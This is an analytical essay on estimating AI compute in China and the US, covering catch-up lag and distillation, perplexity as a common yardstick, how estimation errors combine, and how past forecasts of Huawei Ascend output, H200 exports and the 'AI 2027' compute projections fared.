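The growth rate also determines how many months of catch-up have to be attributed to distillation. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag US models by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open models in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If compute alone implies a lag of 13 months and the observed lag is seven, something else must account for the six-month difference. With 29-fold growth, the difference is only three months.

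The 16-fold yearly fall in the cost of catching up is the wrong rate to use here, because it already includes what followers gain from distillation and the formula needs the leader's rate. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, it would give 80-fold growth and a lead of 7.6 months, leaving almost nothing for distillation.

Distillation may not account for all of the unexplained part. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream, because Chinese labs also benefit from published techniques and from datasets that become cheaper after a few months. It suspects that these benefits total somewhat more than 6.5 months. On the other hand, it thinks American labs' habit of holding back finished models adds about two months to their real lead. A real lag of nine months would leave only four months for all these channels together, equivalent to a factor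 of about 2.4 in compute. Both the institute's fourfold gain and a twofold gain are within the range of the R1 and mini-model evidence.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* pairs a fivefold American compute advantage with a Chinese lag of three to six months. At 13-fold annual growth, a fivefold gap alone would put China 7.5 months behind, so this forecast also leaves room for China to get some help in catching up.

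All these figures measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, instead defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another, which depends on how fast the follower advances. If Chinese effective compute grew only eightfold a year, a lab 16 times behind would need 16 months to reach today's American level, even though the Americans passed the lab's present level 13 months ago.

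### Perplexity as a yardstick

Multipliers would be easier to compare if every lab reported the same measure of progress. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, mainly as a basis for agreed limits on AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^0.91 ≈ 2.5 equally likely tokens.

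Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The models are tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they haven't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

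In principle, an estimator could turn these scores into effective compute. The DeepMind loss formula, with both exponents near 0.3 and the best balance of parameters and tokens, implies that the removable part of the loss shrinks as C^−0.15. The calculation also needs E, the loss that no model can get below, and Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses (Mint's *Explained* reproduces the list). If the floor were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take

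((0.91 − 0.3) / (0.76 − 0.3))^(1/0.15) ≈ 7

times as much effective compute. If it were 0.6, the same improvement would take about 80 times as much. The published scores rank OpenAI's base models, but they don't give a usable multiplier.

Comparing labs is harder still, because each lab has its own test text, and models that split text into tokens differently get different scores per token even if they predict the text equally well. Microsoft's AI chief objected more generally that labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to work together. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that labs could game it easily.

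OpenAI's own data support the first of those points. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score, although they came out nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. Pretraining loss therefore gives the two models about equal effective compute, even though GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable.

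A Chinese and an American model with equal effective compute can differ in the same way, and a distilled model is especially likely to be uneven. Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, NDTV reports. A joint American and British assessment found the same model well below the latest American ones in cyber capabilities, according to Heffernan. The coding result would justify a large multiplier for Moonshot and the cyber result a much smaller one, so anyone making an estimate has to specify which ability it's meant to match.

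## How past estimates fared and how to state the uncertainty

A hardware estimate multiplies and divides several uncertain numbers. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the result is less uncertain than the worst case suggests. The largest misses in forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 came from hidden stockpiles and government decisions, which a range around MFU doesn't cover.

### How errors combine

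Suppose an estimator wants to know how many days a lab needs for a Kimi K3-scale run. The training compute could be wrong by a factor of 2 either way, MFU by 1.5, productive time by 1.4 and the number of chips by 1.4. If all four errors pushed the answer the same way, it would be wrong by a factor of 5.9. Independent errors rarely line up like that. When inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

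combined factor = exp √[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.4)²] = exp(0.93) ≈ 2.5.

If each of the four factors gives a 90% range, the combined factor of 2.5 roughly does too. Cunningham's estimate of 49 days for 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would then become 19 to 125 days. Learning the exact training compute, the largest source of error, would cut the combined factor to 1.9, while learning the exact productive time would only cut it to 2.4.

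In practice the errors often share a cause. Immature software lowers MFU and makes a run crash more often. The combined factor would be 2.9 if the errors in MFU and productive time always moved together, and 4.1 if every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5. Separate estimates can also share an assumption. Several analysts use the 30% MFU that Huawei reported for one model, so their agreement about Ascend's speed is weak evidence that they are right.

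Linked errors can also offset each other. Meituan's disclosures about LongCat-2.0 leave a fairly narrow range for the delivered speed of its chips, so a higher MFU would imply a lower productive time. Treating MFU and productive time as independent would make the range too wide, so it is better to estimate delivered speed directly.

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. It can handle things the square-root rule can't, such as a 100% cap on productive time or a total that adds up several sources of chips. It can also include correlations if the estimator specifies them. But however many draws it runs, it can't correct a bad range or add a possibility that the estimator left out. For example, the median of Zakaria's smuggling simulation rose by 30% when news of the Supermicro case broke.

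### Huawei's output in 2025

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000.

| Source of the figure | Date | Ascend chips in 2025 | Share of Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's reported target | February 2025 | 400,000 | 50% |
| Mizuho Securities | May 2025 | 700,000 | 88% |
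| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | 25% |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | 101% |

The target of 400,000 comes from a Financial Times report, which Tsai and Li relay in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) gives the Mizuho forecast. Epoch's model draws on SemiAnalysis's data, so the close match between the two isn't independent confirmation.

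*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as referring to "production capacity", but Huawei could also draw on its stockpiles of TSMC dies and foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the US memory controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's 2025 output needed about 1.5 million dies, half of what TSMC had supplied.

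Kessler's figure of 200,000 may have been close for chips made from new Chinese dies. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites JP Morgan's estimate that a Chinese-made 910C takes eight months from bare wafer to finished module. At that pace, only wafers started by about April could have become chips in 2025. But as a limit on the chips reaching Chinese companies, the figure was wrong by a factor of four.

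The TSMC dies were public knowledge. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, repeated the 400,000 target and warned in a footnote that output might be even lower because SMIC produced so many defective dies. They noted in another footnote that TSMC had shipped over 2 million dies to Huawei's shell companies. Those dies were enough for a million 910Cs, and SMIC's defects don't affect them. Mizuho assumed an even worse yield for the 910C, about 30%, and its estimate was still close.

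Some published figures count dies and are easy to mistake for chip counts. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei planned up to 1 million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 requires 3 million dies, nearly twice Huawei's planned number, because each of those chips has two dies.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 now looks much too low. It expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and, assuming no smuggling, thought Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch estimates a similar number of chips with Chinese HBM, but most of the 1.5 million chips in its total use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or slower memory. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. It may still be right about training, in which case its forecast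 was more accurate for pretraining hardware than for total output.

### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

After the US agreed to allow H200 sales, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of the total to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei's Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

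At 8 bits, a B300 is 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the forecast implies roughly 440,000 H200s. By 11 May the US government had approved about twice that number, 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*.

China's government let in very few of these chips. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US licence but had to keep most outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If five companies received 10,000 each, legal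 imports came to about 22,000 B300-equivalents, a ninth of the forecast.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered all the stored chips. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler said in July that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. Either Nvidia hadn't recorded most of the stored chips as licensed sales to China, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

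Without any H200s, Grunewald's forecast would have been 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of his range. His total may still be about right, and is probably inside his range, because he expected far too many H200s and far too few Huawei Ascends. He forecast about 80,000 B300-equivalents of Ascends, while Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output converts to about 390,000 at 8 bits and 180,000 at 4 bits.

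For a lab planning a pretraining run, the mix of chips matters more than the total, because an H200 is much easier to train on than an Ascend, especially the Ascend 950PR.

### China's compute in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's stock of AI chips would reach 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

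That success was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to roughly double in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, it tripled, so it must have started nearer 7 million. The forecast for 2026 looks slightly low, since Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's output alone would bring the total to 43 million.

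Dean expected Chinese companies to use 13–14% of the world's AI compute throughout. Epoch estimates that they legally owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips adds about 3 percentage points and Zakaria's estimate of rented capacity adds 5, for a total of about 14%. Dean therefore forecast the overall share well but got the breakdown wrong. Dean expected China's four largest technology companies alone to own 9%, nearly twice what Epoch estimates all Chinese buyers legally owned.

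China's share may have fallen since then. The Institute for Progress's October count of 4.6 million H100e would be at most 11% of the world total, although ChinaTalk's 6 million would still be about 14%.

The forecast of how China would use its chips has fared worst. The AI Futures Project's scenario had China start pooling its compute in 2026 and continue until a single national project held 10% of the world's total, or two thirds of China's. China's chips still belong to many competing companies. The largest reported cluster available to a Chinese lab, ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, is about 2% of the Institute for Progress's total. The scenario allowed until 2027 for most of the pooling, but there is little sign of it so far.

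### Which inputs to trust

Published chip specifications have been reliable. In mid-2025, TechNode put the 910C's 16-bit speed at 800 trillion FLOP/s, and Blablová and Rahman put it at about 750 trillion, a difference of 6%. By contrast, forecasts of Huawei's output that year differed by a factor of four. Specifications projected before a chip's release are less reliable. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to reach 6 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, but Nvidia now rates it at 4 PFLOP/s.

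Operation counts are also dependable when a developer publishes its parameters and tokens. For Reflection's Beam, they closely matched the company's own utilization figures.

Past estimates went wrong mostly in their assumptions about decisions and hidden stocks of hardware. H200s could reach Chinese labs in large numbers only if the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia all agreed. If each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three did would be 51%. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, even though US policy hadn't changed. New products also made forecasts wrong. CNA reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules.

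When an estimate depends on a decision, giving a separate figure for each possible decision, with its probability, is clearer than giving a range around one central number. Ranges are better suited to quantities such as MFU. Grunewald's forecast would have been 320,000 B300-equivalents with the H200s and 128,000 without them, and a figure halfway between would have described neither outcome. For China's stock in early 2027, one case would leave the H200s in Hong Kong and the other would add as many as 600,000 H100e.

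### Questions to ask of an estimate

1. Which number format do the chip speeds use? The B300's lead over the Ascend 950DT is half as large again at 4 bits as at 8.
2. Are the speeds dense or sparse? Nvidia's sparse speeds are often twice its dense ones.
3. Does "chip" mean a die or a finished package?
4. Does the compute or cost cover the final run or the whole programme? The programme may take at least five times as much.
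5. Does the lab own its chips or rent them? It could lose chips rented abroad under the November 2026 rule.
6. Are the chips at one site or many? Chips at separate sites count towards the same run only if the lab can link them well enough.
7. What date does the estimate describe? China's official figure for its AI computing capacity rose by 63% between December 2025 and September 2026.
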